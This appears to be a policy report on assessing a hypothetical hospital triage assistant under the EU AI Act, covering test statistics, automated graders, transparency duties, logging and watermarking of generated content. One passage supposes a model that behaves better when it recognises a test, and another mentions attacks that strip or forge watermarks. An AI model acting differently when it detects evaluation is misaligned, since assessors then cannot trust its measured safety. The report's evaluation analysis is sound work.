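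The assessor needs to know how many times the provider ran a test. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of showing no failures in a test of 3,000 cases. If the provider runs ten such tests with fresh cases and reports only the best, the chance that it reports no failures rises to 40%. Article 9 requires the provider to define metrics and thresholds beforehand, but an assessor should also ask for the results of every test.

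### Further problems with language models

These calculations assume that each test has one correct result that anyone can observe. Language models complicate this in ways that differ between models and between versions of the same model, so an assessor has to measure the effects on the system that hospitals will use. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft standard on evaluating language systems that is to cover how to choose, carry out and interpret such measurements.

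#### Variable output

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same patient's answers can lead to different rankings. If the assistant gets a case wrong once in 20 attempts, a single test of that case will miss the problem 95% of the time. Testing many different cases once each still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it can't show whether every patient faces a small risk or a few face a large one.

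An assessor can run some of the most serious cases 20 or 50 times each, but shouldn't count the repetitions as independent cases, because they don't involve new patients.

#### Sensitivity to wording

A patient may describe the same problem as "pressure in my chest", "my chest feels tight" or "can't get my breath, chest is bad". The assessor can ask doctors to write pairs of descriptions that should receive the same ranking, then count how often the rankings differ. An average score can hide these differences. If a change of wording makes 20 rankings in 400 worse and another 20 better, the score stays the same even though the assistant ranked 40 patients differently for no medical reason.

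#### Errors by automated graders

The urgency ranking is easy to score, because the assessor can compare it with the ranking that doctors agreed on. The follow-up questions are harder to score, because somebody has to read each conversation and decide whether the assistant asked what it should have. For 3,000 conversations, the company may use a second language model for this.

Suppose this grader detects 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If three of the 3,000 conversations are bad, it will flag two or three of them, along with about 30 good ones. Doctors can read all the flagged conversations and remove the false alarms, but they will not see any bad conversations that the grader missed. If the doctors confirm no failures, the 95% limit is therefore about 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

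The figure of 80% for the share of mistakes the grader finds is itself an estimate. An assessor can check it by adding conversations that contain known mistakes to the test and counting how many the grader finds. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, because a grader that detects a missing question about chest pain may overlook a subtler omission. If the grader and the assistant run on the same model, both may misinterpret the same patients' messages, and the grader would then miss the assistant's mistakes.

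#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Suppose that, in security tests, a new version attacks outside systems less often than the old one, but more often writes that it may be in a test. An assessor who saw only the lower attack rate could not tell how much of the drop came from the model becoming safer and how much from it recognising the test.

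A triage assistant has less reason for this kind of behaviour than a model that attacks computer systems. But invented cases can mislead an assessor if they are tidier than real ones. A test patient typically lists the relevant symptoms in correct sentences, while a real one may mention a sore knee first and the chest pain last. The assistant may therefore do better with test patients than with real ones, even if it conceals nothing.

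Recorded conversations from real emergency departments reduce both problems, if the hospital may lawfully share them. The company could also run the assistant alongside the existing triage process for a month without showing nurses its rankings, then compare the rankings with what doctors later found. If the assistant performed much worse in this trial than in the earlier tests, the assessor should rely on the trial results.

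## How could an assessor evaluate transparency?

The AI Act obliges companies to pass on information about their systems and models. People call all of these duties transparency, but the information goes to different readers. Four duties matter for the triage assistant:

| Duty | Who receives the information | What an assessor can check | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Authorities and the notified body | Whether it is complete and matches the system | The file describes an older version of the assistant |
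| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The hospital, as deployer | Whether they are true and whether staff understand them | Nurses trust rankings that the company knows to be unreliable |
| Notice that people are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Patients | Whether patients notice and understand it | Patients think a nurse is typing the questions |
| Model documentation and training-data summary (Article 53) | Authorities on request, companies that build on the model and, for the summary, the public | Whether they cover the model in use and agree with test results | The developer lists Polish as a supported language, but the model often misreads it |

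### What each reader should receive

The triage company must write its technical documentation before it sells the assistant, then keep it up to date and available to authorities for ten years. Annex IV requires the documentation to cover, among other things, the intended purpose, the design, the data, signed and dated test reports, and the plan for monitoring the assistant after sale. The company must also describe any pre-trained components, including the rented model, and how it integrated them. Because the assistant is a medical device, one file must cover both the AI Act and medical device law.

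The hospital receives the instructions for use. According to VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), Article 13 requires them to be concise, complete, correct and clear, and to cover the assistant's capabilities and limitations, planned changes, human oversight, hardware, maintenance and logs. They must also state how accurate the assistant is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of patients.

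Patients never see these instructions, but Article 50(1) requires the company to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. Article 50(2) sets a separate duty to mark generated content.

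Under Article 53, authorities can ask the developer for details of the model's design, training, data and energy use. Companies that build on the model get a shorter account of its acceptable uses, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The public gets only a summary of the training content. The triage company might learn from this summary that the developer used a certain medical website, but probably not how many medical conversations in Polish the data contained.

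### Checking that nothing is missing

An assessor can start by comparing each document with a list of what it should contain. Annex IV and Article 13 supply the legal minimum. There is a longer list in CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the European edition of an international standard that classifies information about AI systems. It has four levels, which for the triage assistant could include:

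- **Context:** how the assistant affects nurses' work and the environment.
- **System:** recommended and precluded uses, limitations, and what the assistant logs.
- **Model:** the type of technology, how the developer built it, and whether it depends on other models.
- **Data set:** where the data came from, which languages it contains, and its known biases.

A company can reuse descriptions of components. In CEN's example, a company that builds an open general-purpose model into a larger system can refer to the developer's technical description of the model but write its own list of recommended and precluded uses. It may leave out the developer's list if it considers that list irrelevant. An assessor should read the omitted list anyway, because if the developer advised against medical use, the triage company has to explain why it still used the model.

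ISO/IEC 12792 has no pass mark. Some items don't apply to every system, and a company may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each one. An assessor should therefore ask why an item is missing before treating the omission as a failure. If the triage assistant were the first product of its kind, the company could reasonably omit a comparison with similar products, but not the languages in which it tested the assistant.

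Checking documents against a list is quick, and two assessors with the same list should largely agree on what is missing. But a complete document can still be wrong. As with risk management, most of the eight transparency checks that Buscemi and colleagues derive from the Act examine documents, notices or wording. Only two are tests, and both concern explanations of individual outputs.

### Testing whether the instructions are true

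Suppose the triage company's instructions contain these statements:

- The assistant ranks 97% of patients correctly.
- It is less reliable for children under five.
- Nurses should reassess any patient whose ranking carries the label "limited information".

The assessor should first ask what the 97% measures. If 50 of 1,000 patients are urgent, software that labels them all non-urgent is right 95% of the time. The hospital therefore also needs to know what share of urgent patients the assistant misses.

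To test the company's 97% accuracy figure, the assessor can run the assistant on 1,000 new cases similar to the hospital's own. If the true accuracy is 97%, the assistant will usually get between 960 and 980 right. A result of 940 would be very unlikely, and might mean that the company had tested easier cases or a different version.

The assessor should also test the limitations that the company states. If the company warns about mistakes with four-year-olds but not seven-year-olds, and the assistant makes as many mistakes with both, the company has set the age limit in the wrong place. A vaguer warning, such as "results may vary between patients", would be impossible to disprove, but the assessor should reject it because it doesn't help a nurse decide when to be careful.

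An assessor can easily find some omissions without running the assistant. If the risk management file records that the assistant often ranks Polish speakers too low, and the instructions don't mention this, the company has withheld a known limitation from the hospital.

The assistant may also display a reason for each ranking, such as low blood pressure. The assessor can enter the same case with normal blood pressure and see whether the ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same across many cases, even when the patient has no other serious symptoms, the displayed reasons probably don't reflect how the assistant ranks patients. The assessor can run this test without access to the rented model's parameters.

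### Testing whether nurses understand them

Accurate instructions can still mislead readers. A nurse might take the label "limited information" to mean the patient has little wrong with them, when it means the patient skipped several questions. Buscemi and colleagues include a check that technical terms are explained in plain language, but it wouldn't cover this label, which contains no technical terms.

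The assessor could recruit 20 triage nurses who have never used the assistant and give them as much time to read the instructions as they would have at work. Each nurse then handles several invented patients, including a three-year-old and a man with the "limited information" label. The assessor records what the nurses do, because people often say they understand a text when they don't. A second group without the instructions would show whether reading them makes any difference.

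A test with 20 nurses can reveal common misunderstandings but can't rule out rarer ones. Even if all 20 act correctly, up to 14% of nurses could still misread the label, at 95% confidence. The company should set the required result before the test, and test again with new nurses if it rewrites the instructions.

The instructions must also tell the hospital's technicians how to store the logs and its managers how many nurses must be on duty to review the rankings. A nurse on a night shift won't read a 90-page manual, even if it contains what every reader needs. An assessor could reasonably expect a one-page summary for nurses and test it separately.

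CEN's *Product information relevant to consumers* (2012), a draft guide for people who write standards, already included a chapter on testing and evaluation. It treated comprehensibility, readability and legibility as separate topics.

Assessors have no harmonised standard for judging an AI system's instructions, because the standard is not ready. ETUC reported in February 2026 that a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since split it into three parts, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed all three as under development in July. Part 2, prEN 18229-2, is to contain requirements and guidance on transparency. According to VDE, it was still a draft in November.

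### Reconstructing an event from the logs

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. According to the May 2026 draft of part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), the logs should let someone reconstruct enough of how the system was working to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

An assessor can test this with a real case. Suppose the assistant ranked a woman as non-urgent three months ago, and doctors later found that she had had a stroke. The assessor gives the logs to somebody who knows nothing about the case and asks them to work out what happened. They will need:

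- the versions of the assistant, its instructions to the model, and the model itself;
- the woman's answers and vital signs;
- the questions and ranking that the assistant produced;
- what the nurse did, and when.

The logs have to contain the assistant's actual output, since a rerun may produce a different ranking. They should also show when an expected change does not occur, which CEN counts as an event. An example is an alert that should have reached the nurse but didn't. The company fails the test if the logs can't establish which version of the model ranked the woman. Even good logs may not explain why the model misjudged her symptoms, but investigators can use them to study the case.

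Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability the system needs, based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If the provider never considered that relatives might answer for patients, the assistant may not record who answered. An assessor should therefore choose some events that are missing from the provider's risk assessment.

Logs also have to last long enough. The Act sets a minimum of six months, subject to other laws such as data protection law. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires the provider to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. If a patient complained ten months after a missed stroke, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would already have deleted the evidence.

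The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, another unfinished standard, which describes common logging functions and how to structure the information. ETUC expected it to support Article 12 at least in part. Practical tests will still be needed, because a company's logging system can omit the one fact an investigator needs. The four record-keeping checks in Buscemi and colleagues' list examine whether systems, records and policies are in place, but none requires anyone to reconstruct an event.

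### Telling patients that they are dealing with AI

A patient in an emergency department may assume that the questions on the tablet come from a nurse in the next room or from a fixed questionnaire. The company therefore can't rely on the exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious.

An assessor can let 30 people use the tablet and then ask them who or what wrote the questions. If 12 say a nurse did, the notice has failed, even if it was on the screen the whole time. The test group should include people with poor eyesight and people who use the assistant in a second language. Patients must get the notice no later than their first interaction with the assistant.

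This test lies outside the conformity assessment, but the hospital could ask for it in the purchase contract.

### Scoring model developers from outside

Researchers can also compare developers' transparency without any special access. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and gave 13 of them a score out of 100. The scoring indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. For example, a company can earn points by naming its main sources of training data, describing how it processed the data, and stating which languages the data contains.

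Seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers compiled reports on the other six companies. They used AI agents to help find information and manually checked everything the agents retrieved.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Some of the fall may be due to new criteria, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that this was the first edition to change the original indicators. But some companies did withdraw information, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A company that relies on a developer's documentation should therefore keep its own copy.

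Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. The triage company would need to know the extent of that overlap to interpret a high score on medical questions.

The main objection to such an index is that it measures how much a developer discloses, not whether the disclosures are true. A developer that published a detailed but false account of its training data could outscore an honest one that published nothing. Effort also affects scores, as companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. A company can also earn points by disclosing bad practices.

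The index is still useful for checking how complete a developer's disclosures are, because customers, journalists and assessors can look for evidence against a specific claim only after the developer has made it public. But the triage company's notified body shouldn't accept a developer's high score as evidence about the model. The score may also be for a different model, because the index covers only each company's flagship, and the 2025 edition scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which their developers have since surpassed.

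### What trade secrets can justify

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. CEN's edition of ISO/IEC 12792 mentions proprietary source code, contracts that prevent a company from naming who funded a data set, and the privacy of workers who label data. Article 53 also protects trade secrets when developers give information to companies that build on their models.

These reasons are much weaker when an assessor asks for the information. Article 78 of the Act requires notified bodies to keep what they learn confidential, so a developer has no reason to withhold a document from them just because competitors would want it. If the triage company's contract with the developer allows this access, the notified body could confirm that the training data included Polish medical conversations without naming the sources.

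The triage company also cannot use trade secrecy to hide a weakness from the hospital. If it knows that the assistant misses more heart attacks in women than in men, it has to tell the hospital, even if a competitor could guess from this that the company's test or training data contained too few women. The company can keep the data itself secret.

Outsiders can't repeat confidential checks. A notified body could partly make up for this by publishing a short account of which documents it examined, what it tested and which questions it couldn't answer. A hospital would then know, for example, if nobody had verified the developer's description of the training data.

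## How could an assessor evaluate the watermarking and labelling of generated content?

The notice on the tablet informs patients while they are using the triage assistant, but it doesn't reach people who later come across a generated text or video elsewhere. The AI Act has two further duties to cover those people. Article 50(2) requires the provider to mark generated content so that a machine can detect it, and Article 50(4) requires the deployer to label deepfakes and some published texts so that people can see what they are.

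Suppose the triage company adds two features. Patients whom the hospital sends home get a generated advice sheet of about 300 words, as a PDF or on the tablet. They can also watch a video in which a realistic generated nurse shows how to change a dressing. Article 50 requires the company to mark both the sheet and the video, and the hospital to label the video. The statutory conformity assessment does not cover these duties, so an assessor would check compliance for the company, the hospital or an authority.

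### What Article 50(2) requires

The duty covers generated audio, images, video and text. The technical solutions for marking and detecting this content must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take account of the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's July 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Nobody has to mark content generated before August.

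The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, define the four qualities:

| Quality | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the solution to recognise the system's output | The detector answers "0.71", and patients don't know what that means |
| Reliable | It tells this output from other content in normal conditions | The detector flags a leaflet that a nurse wrote |
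| Robust | It still does so after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks | The mark disappears when somebody records the video from a screen |
| Interoperable | It works across different companies' systems | A journalist has to try 30 detectors |

According to the European Commission, technical feasibility does not depend on the provider's own resources, so a company with ten employees can't use a lack of engineers as an excuse. But no provider has to use a method that isn't yet on the market. An assessor who finds that a detector misses a fifth of the advice sheets therefore also needs to know whether a better detector is on the market before concluding that the company has broken the law.

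The assessor should begin by listing which outputs need a mark. Summaries need one, but spelling corrections, translations, transcriptions and source code don't. If the triage assistant also summarises each patient's answers for the nurse, the company might invoke an exemption for business applications. This exemption covers only strictly technical output that stays inside the organisations involved. The Commission gives engineering designs as an example, and it is hard to put a clinical summary in the same category.

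### The code of practice on marking

As with general-purpose models, a voluntary code supplies the detail. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. Free-form text, such as the words in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough.

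Text shorter than 200 tokens, the words and word-parts a language model processes, needs no watermark. Three hundred English words are roughly 400 tokens. The advice sheet therefore needs both layers when it is a PDF, but only a watermark when it is shown on the tablet. The assistant's follow-up questions are too short to need either.

Signatories must also offer a free detector, which must normally be open to the public if the public may see the content. But for watermarks in free-form text, a provider may restrict access to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results are less dependable.

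The code sets no numerical pass marks. Providers must demonstrate "low error rates", but the code doesn't define "low", and it states that no quantitative metric exists for effectiveness. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, providers test against internal ones, with the option of involving independent experts. A provider can therefore choose easy samples and a lenient threshold, and an outside assessor would be most useful in checking those two choices.

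The European Commission (2026) lists 95 organisations that have signed the marking code's section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, although Meta did not sign the code for general-purpose models. xAI and Midjourney are not on the list. Signing has the same limited legal effect as signing the code for general-purpose models. The Commission expects companies that do not sign to compare their own measures with those in the marking code.

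### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. The best-known standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. For the video of the nurse, it works roughly like this:

1. The company's software writes a statement that an AI system generated the video, with the time.
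2. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the video, and adds it to the statement.
3. It signs the statement with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature against the company's public certificate.

If anyone has altered the video since it was signed, the fingerprints won't match. An assessor can test this by changing a few files and confirming that verification fails. They should also try an expired certificate and ask who in the company can use the secret key. False alarms are hardly a concern, because a genuine recording can't acquire a valid signature by accident. But the signature only shows who made the statement, so a dishonest company could sign a false one.

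Metadata is easily lost. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and many websites discard metadata when they process an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, complete with C2PA metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the footage wasn't real. A missing signature is therefore almost no evidence of where a video came from.

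### Watermarks in images and video

A watermark is part of the content itself. To watermark an image, software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. The software can add the pattern while the model is generating the image or afterwards. The pattern usually extends over the whole image, so some of it can survive cropping or compression, though each weakens it.

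Most watermark detectors calculate a score and report a mark when it passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold helps the detector find more damaged marks, but it also flags more genuine photographs. Even small error rates matter because companies use these tools on so much content. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal et al., 2025) reported that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

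*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately, so an assessor would have had no adequate mark to test in most of them. The study was done before the marking duty applied, so the finding is a baseline and doesn't measure compliance.

### Watermarks in text

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that much later work builds on. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each candidate a probability. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to select a share of the vocabulary, say a quarter, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. The favoured quarter changes at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern.

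The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out which tokens the software would have favoured at each step and counts how many the text contains. Human writing should contain about a quarter by chance. The detector then calculates how far the text departs from this:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the favoured share and G is the number of favoured tokens found. If 80 of 200 tokens are favoured and g is 0.25, the expected number by chance is 50, and z is about 4.9. If a hospital secretary then rewrites some sentences and G falls to 65, z drops to about 2.4, and a detector with a threshold of 4 misses the text.

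Longer texts are easier. The table keeps the same proportions, with 40% of tokens favoured before editing and 32.5% after:

| Tokens | z before editing | z after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 800 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

On average, the edited text needs about 530 tokens to reach a z of 4. Similarly, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in a 2024 follow-up that their detector needed an average of 800 tokens after strong human paraphrasing, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

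Mixing generated text with human writing has the same effect as editing it. If a journalist adds 200 watermarked tokens to 600 of their own, z falls from 4.9 for the generated passage alone to about 2.4 for the whole article, even though the passage is unchanged.

The method also depends on how much choice the model has over the next word. After "The capital of France is", there is only one sensible next word, and the software can't favour another without making the text wrong. Advice sheets contain many fixed phrases and drug names, so they will probably carry a weaker mark than a short story of the same length. A developer's results on stories are therefore poor evidence about the advice sheets.

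### A test protocol

For the advice sheet and the video, an assessor could report six results:

| Measurement | Sample | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Leaflets and videos made by people | Share wrongly flagged |
| Detection | New advice sheets and videos from the finished system | Share detected at that false-positive rate |
| Survival | The same items after ordinary handling | Share detected after each kind of change |
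| Quality | Output with and without the watermark | Differences in errors and readers' ratings |
| Language and length | Separate samples for each | All of the above, without averaging |
| Outside detection | People who have only the public detector | Share who reach the right conclusion |

#### Why the false-positive rate comes first

A detection rate means little by itself, because a provider can raise it by lowering the threshold. The table shows this for texts of 200 tokens, assuming each token is favoured independently with a probability of 40% in unedited text, 32.5% in edited text and 25% in human writing.

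| Threshold for z | Unedited texts detected | Edited texts detected | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 30% | 0.17% |
| 4 | 79% | 8% | 0.006% |

A detector with a threshold of 4 misses about a fifth of these texts even when they are unedited. A typical text scores 4.9, but texts with fewer favoured tokens score lower. A company that advertised 99% detection could be using a threshold of 2, and a university checking 10,000 honest student answers at that threshold would wrongly flag about 230. The assessor should therefore fix an acceptable false-positive rate before comparing detection rates.

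The acceptable error rate depends on what happens to people whose work is flagged. A newsroom that follows up each flag with a phone call can tolerate more errors than a university that opens disciplinary proceedings.

The assessor shouldn't rely on a formula for the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 4, the usual normal approximation for z gives one false alarm in 32,000, but an exact calculation for 200 tokens gives about one in 16,000. The rate can be higher still for real documents, because they share wording. If the key happens to favour the words in "call your doctor if the pain gets worse", every human-written leaflet with that sentence gets a higher score.

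To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 independent human texts without a false alarm. That is far more than the 3,000 cases in the triage tests, but a detector can process them overnight and no doctor has to judge the results. It is harder to find texts that are certainly human, though leaflets from before 2020 are a fairly safe choice. The sample should also include output from other AI systems, because the detector is supposed to recognise only its own system's watermark.

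#### Survival of ordinary handling

Bontcheva and colleagues write that a mark should, as far as technically feasible, withstand changes including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing followed by scanning. An assessor could apply each change to 1,000 advice sheets, keeping the threshold the same throughout.

Printing a PDF and scanning it back in removes its metadata, but the watermark in the words should survive if the scanner reads them correctly. The watermark is less likely to survive translation, which replaces almost every token. The assessor should therefore report the result for each change separately.

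The code also covers deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove a mark or copy one onto other content. A copied mark can do more damage than a missing one, because it could make a genuine recording of a politician look generated. Specialists should test these attacks under confidentiality. The public report can give the success rate and the skill and time required without describing the method.

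#### Effect on quality

A watermark isn't worth having if it makes an advice sheet less accurate. The code requires watermarks to be imperceptible but has no test for their effect on quality, so the assessor has to add one. Doctors could read several hundred pairs of sheets, one watermarked and one not, in random order, and record the errors in each. Doses deserve special attention, since "once a day" and "twice a day" are equally fluent.

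The largest published test is in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's text watermark. The test compared users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference. This is good evidence that chatbot users don't notice the watermark, but weaker evidence about medical accuracy, because a patient may give a thumbs-up to a well-written sheet with the wrong dose.

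#### Languages and lengths

Under the code, providers must test content of varying length, size, diversity and meaning. The code doesn't name language separately, though language affects the result. In Polish, the grammar often dictates a word's ending, so the model has no choice over some tokens, and those tokens carry no mark. A Polish sheet could therefore have more tokens than an English sheet with the same medical content and still be harder to detect. If the hospital uses both languages, the assessor needs a full sample of each.

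#### Detection by outsiders

The assessor can give 30 people a mixture of marked and unmarked files and access to the public detector, then ask them what they conclude about each file. Some will probably take "no mark found" to mean that a person made the file, although it may have come from a system with a different watermark or lost its mark after it was generated. If many people make this mistake, the provider should change the wording of the detector's result, even if the detector made no errors.

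The test should cover practical obstacles to using the detector, because one that requires an account, works only in English or takes ten minutes is of limited use to a patient. Uploads also need protection, because an advice sheet reveals something about the patient's health. The code requires providers to delete uploaded content immediately after detection, which the assessor can check in the detector's storage and logs.

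### Labels that people can see

The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles something existing and falsely appears authentic. The nurse in the dressing video doesn't exist, but the European Commission considers it enough that the person could plausibly exist, so the hospital has to label the video. The hospital wouldn't have to label a video of a cartoon dragon changing a dressing, but the company would still have to mark the file.

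Under the code, the main element of a visible label is the acronym "AI". Viewers must be able to recognise it immediately, without clicking on anything, and it must stay on screen long enough for them to notice it. An audio deepfake normally needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start. The rules are lighter for works that are evidently artistic or satirical.

The assessor can test the label much like the notice on the tablet, by playing the video in a waiting room and then asking patients whether the nurse was real. Some patients should start watching halfway through, because the Commission expects further disclosure later in the video if viewers may miss the beginning.

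Generated text needs a visible label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The advice sheet doesn't need one because it goes to one patient. A generated article on the hospital's website about a flu outbreak would need one, unless a person had reviewed the article and somebody held editorial responsibility for it. The assessor should ask for evidence of the review, such as a draft with corrections, and should reject approvals made too quickly for the editor to have read the articles, such as 200 in an hour.

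### A standard that assessors can already test against

China has written down measurements that are missing in Europe. Its mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect on 1 September 2025 together with rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China. It distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels in a file's metadata. The requirements include:

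- **Images:** the text of the label must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side is long.
- **Video:** a label of the same relative height must appear at the start for at least two seconds.
- **Audio:** the file must contain a spoken label or the rhythm of the letters "AI" in Morse code.
- **Metadata:** a field called "AIGC" must state whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be generated, and identify the producer.

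In a 1,080 by 1,920 pixel picture, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high. A laboratory could generate 10,000 files and check most of these requirements automatically, and a second laboratory should get the same result. The European code allows labels of any size as long as people can clearly distinguish them, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same label complies.

The Chinese standard is precise about the properties that are easiest to measure, but it doesn't test whether a label survives a screenshot or a crop. The accompanying rules encourage watermarks without requiring them, so a file can pass every check and still lose its hidden label the first time somebody shares it. European standard-writers could adopt the same kind of fixed, repeatable measurements, but they would have to add tests of robustness, for which no harmonised standard yet exists.

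### What a certificate for one system could cover

Within one system, an assessor can measure how often the detector finds the mark, how often it gives false positives, and how clear its answers are. The assessor can also measure whether the mark survives changes to the content and how it affects the content's quality. A certificate could list these results for a particular version of the system and its detector.

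The text watermark has to be added while the model generates the text, so the triage company normally depends on the model's developer for it. Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to models, and the Commission only encourages their developers to build in marking. The company may use the developer's watermark and test results, but it remains responsible for the outcome. The assessor should still test finished advice sheets, because the company's own software may shorten or rearrange the text after the model generates it.

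Open models are harder to assess because whoever runs one also runs the software that adds the mark, and can leave it out. A certificate for the developer's own service would not show whether copies run by other people mark their output.

An assessor can't certify interoperability by examining only one system. In June 2026 IPTC, a standards body for the news media, described how fact-checkers had to upload an image by hand to each AI company's detector. Apart from signed metadata, there was no common method. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to introduce one. They may agree on a shared way to query each other's detectors, add a public signpost to their content showing which detector to use, or build a joint detector.

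Querying every detector increases the chance of a false positive. If 95 signatories each ran their own detector, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, about 9% of human works would be flagged by at least one detector. A signpost would reduce this problem, because a checker would run only the detector it indicated. Until such methods exist, an assessor can verify that a company has published a working interface, but not that other companies' tools will use it correctly.

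The certificate does not cover social platforms either. Article 50 does not oblige platforms that only distribute other people's content to preserve marks, although the Commission encourages them to. An assessor could upload the dressing video to the ten platforms that patients use most and record which ones preserve the marks. The results would apply only to that week, since any platform can change how it processes uploads without telling the triage company.

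## What happened when such assessments were tried?

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so evidence of how assessments work in practice has to come from research projects, voluntary trials and other countries' rules. Four cases are detailed enough to compare:

| Where and when | Who checks | What they check | General-purpose model involved? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
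| Austria, 2026 | The system's own developers | Emotion recognition for an art installation | No | Passed in the two areas examined |
| Luxembourg and Sweden, 2025 | Researchers working with the vehicle maker Scania | Software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles | No | None, because the case only illustrates a method |
| Singapore, 2025 | 16 specialist testing firms | 17 applications of generative AI | Yes, in all 17 | Methods and lessons, but no scores |
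| China, since November 2025 | Providers, with authorities and third parties able to use the same tests | Generative AI services offered to the public | Yes, for chatbots and similar services | Pass marks, but no results |

### Two small systems

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a system they had rebuilt. It is part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's mood. The system uses a webcam image of the viewer's face to classify the mood as anger, fear, calm or surprise. Its first version had about 1,700 parameters, while a large language model has billions.

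The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It is a long questionnaire about six aspects of an AI system: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each criterion, the assessor gathers evidence and uses it to argue that the system is good enough. The researchers examined only reliability and fairness because they didn't have time to assess other aspects that carried a similar level of risk.

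The first version recognised 54% of expressions correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing, so on paper it looked mediocre but usable. When the researchers ran it, its average confidence in its answers was only 27%, barely above the 25% it would have with no preference among the four emotions. They also couldn't assess fairness, because the photographs came without information about people's age, sex or ethnicity, so they used software to estimate these from the faces. They then added more photographs and trained a larger network.

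| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Unknown | 70% and 66% |
| Largest gap between ethnic groups | Unknown | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Unknown | 46% |

The accuracy figures come from different sets of photographs, so easier pictures may explain part of the improvement. The fairness figures depend on software having guessed people's age, sex and ethnicity correctly.

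The researchers concluded that the second version met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. But they required at least 60% accuracy without explaining why, and they called the gap between ethnic groups acceptable without setting a limit. They accepted the poor result for older people because they could find no more training data and the installation wasn't mainly for that age group. That may be reasonable for an art installation, and they acknowledged that other uses would require a better result.

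They also counted the rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability. However, the second version was right 68% of the time with an average confidence of 79%, so it was overconfident, assuming the average covers all its answers. The first version was underconfident. Overconfidence could be worse if somebody relies on the confidence score to decide when to check an answer.

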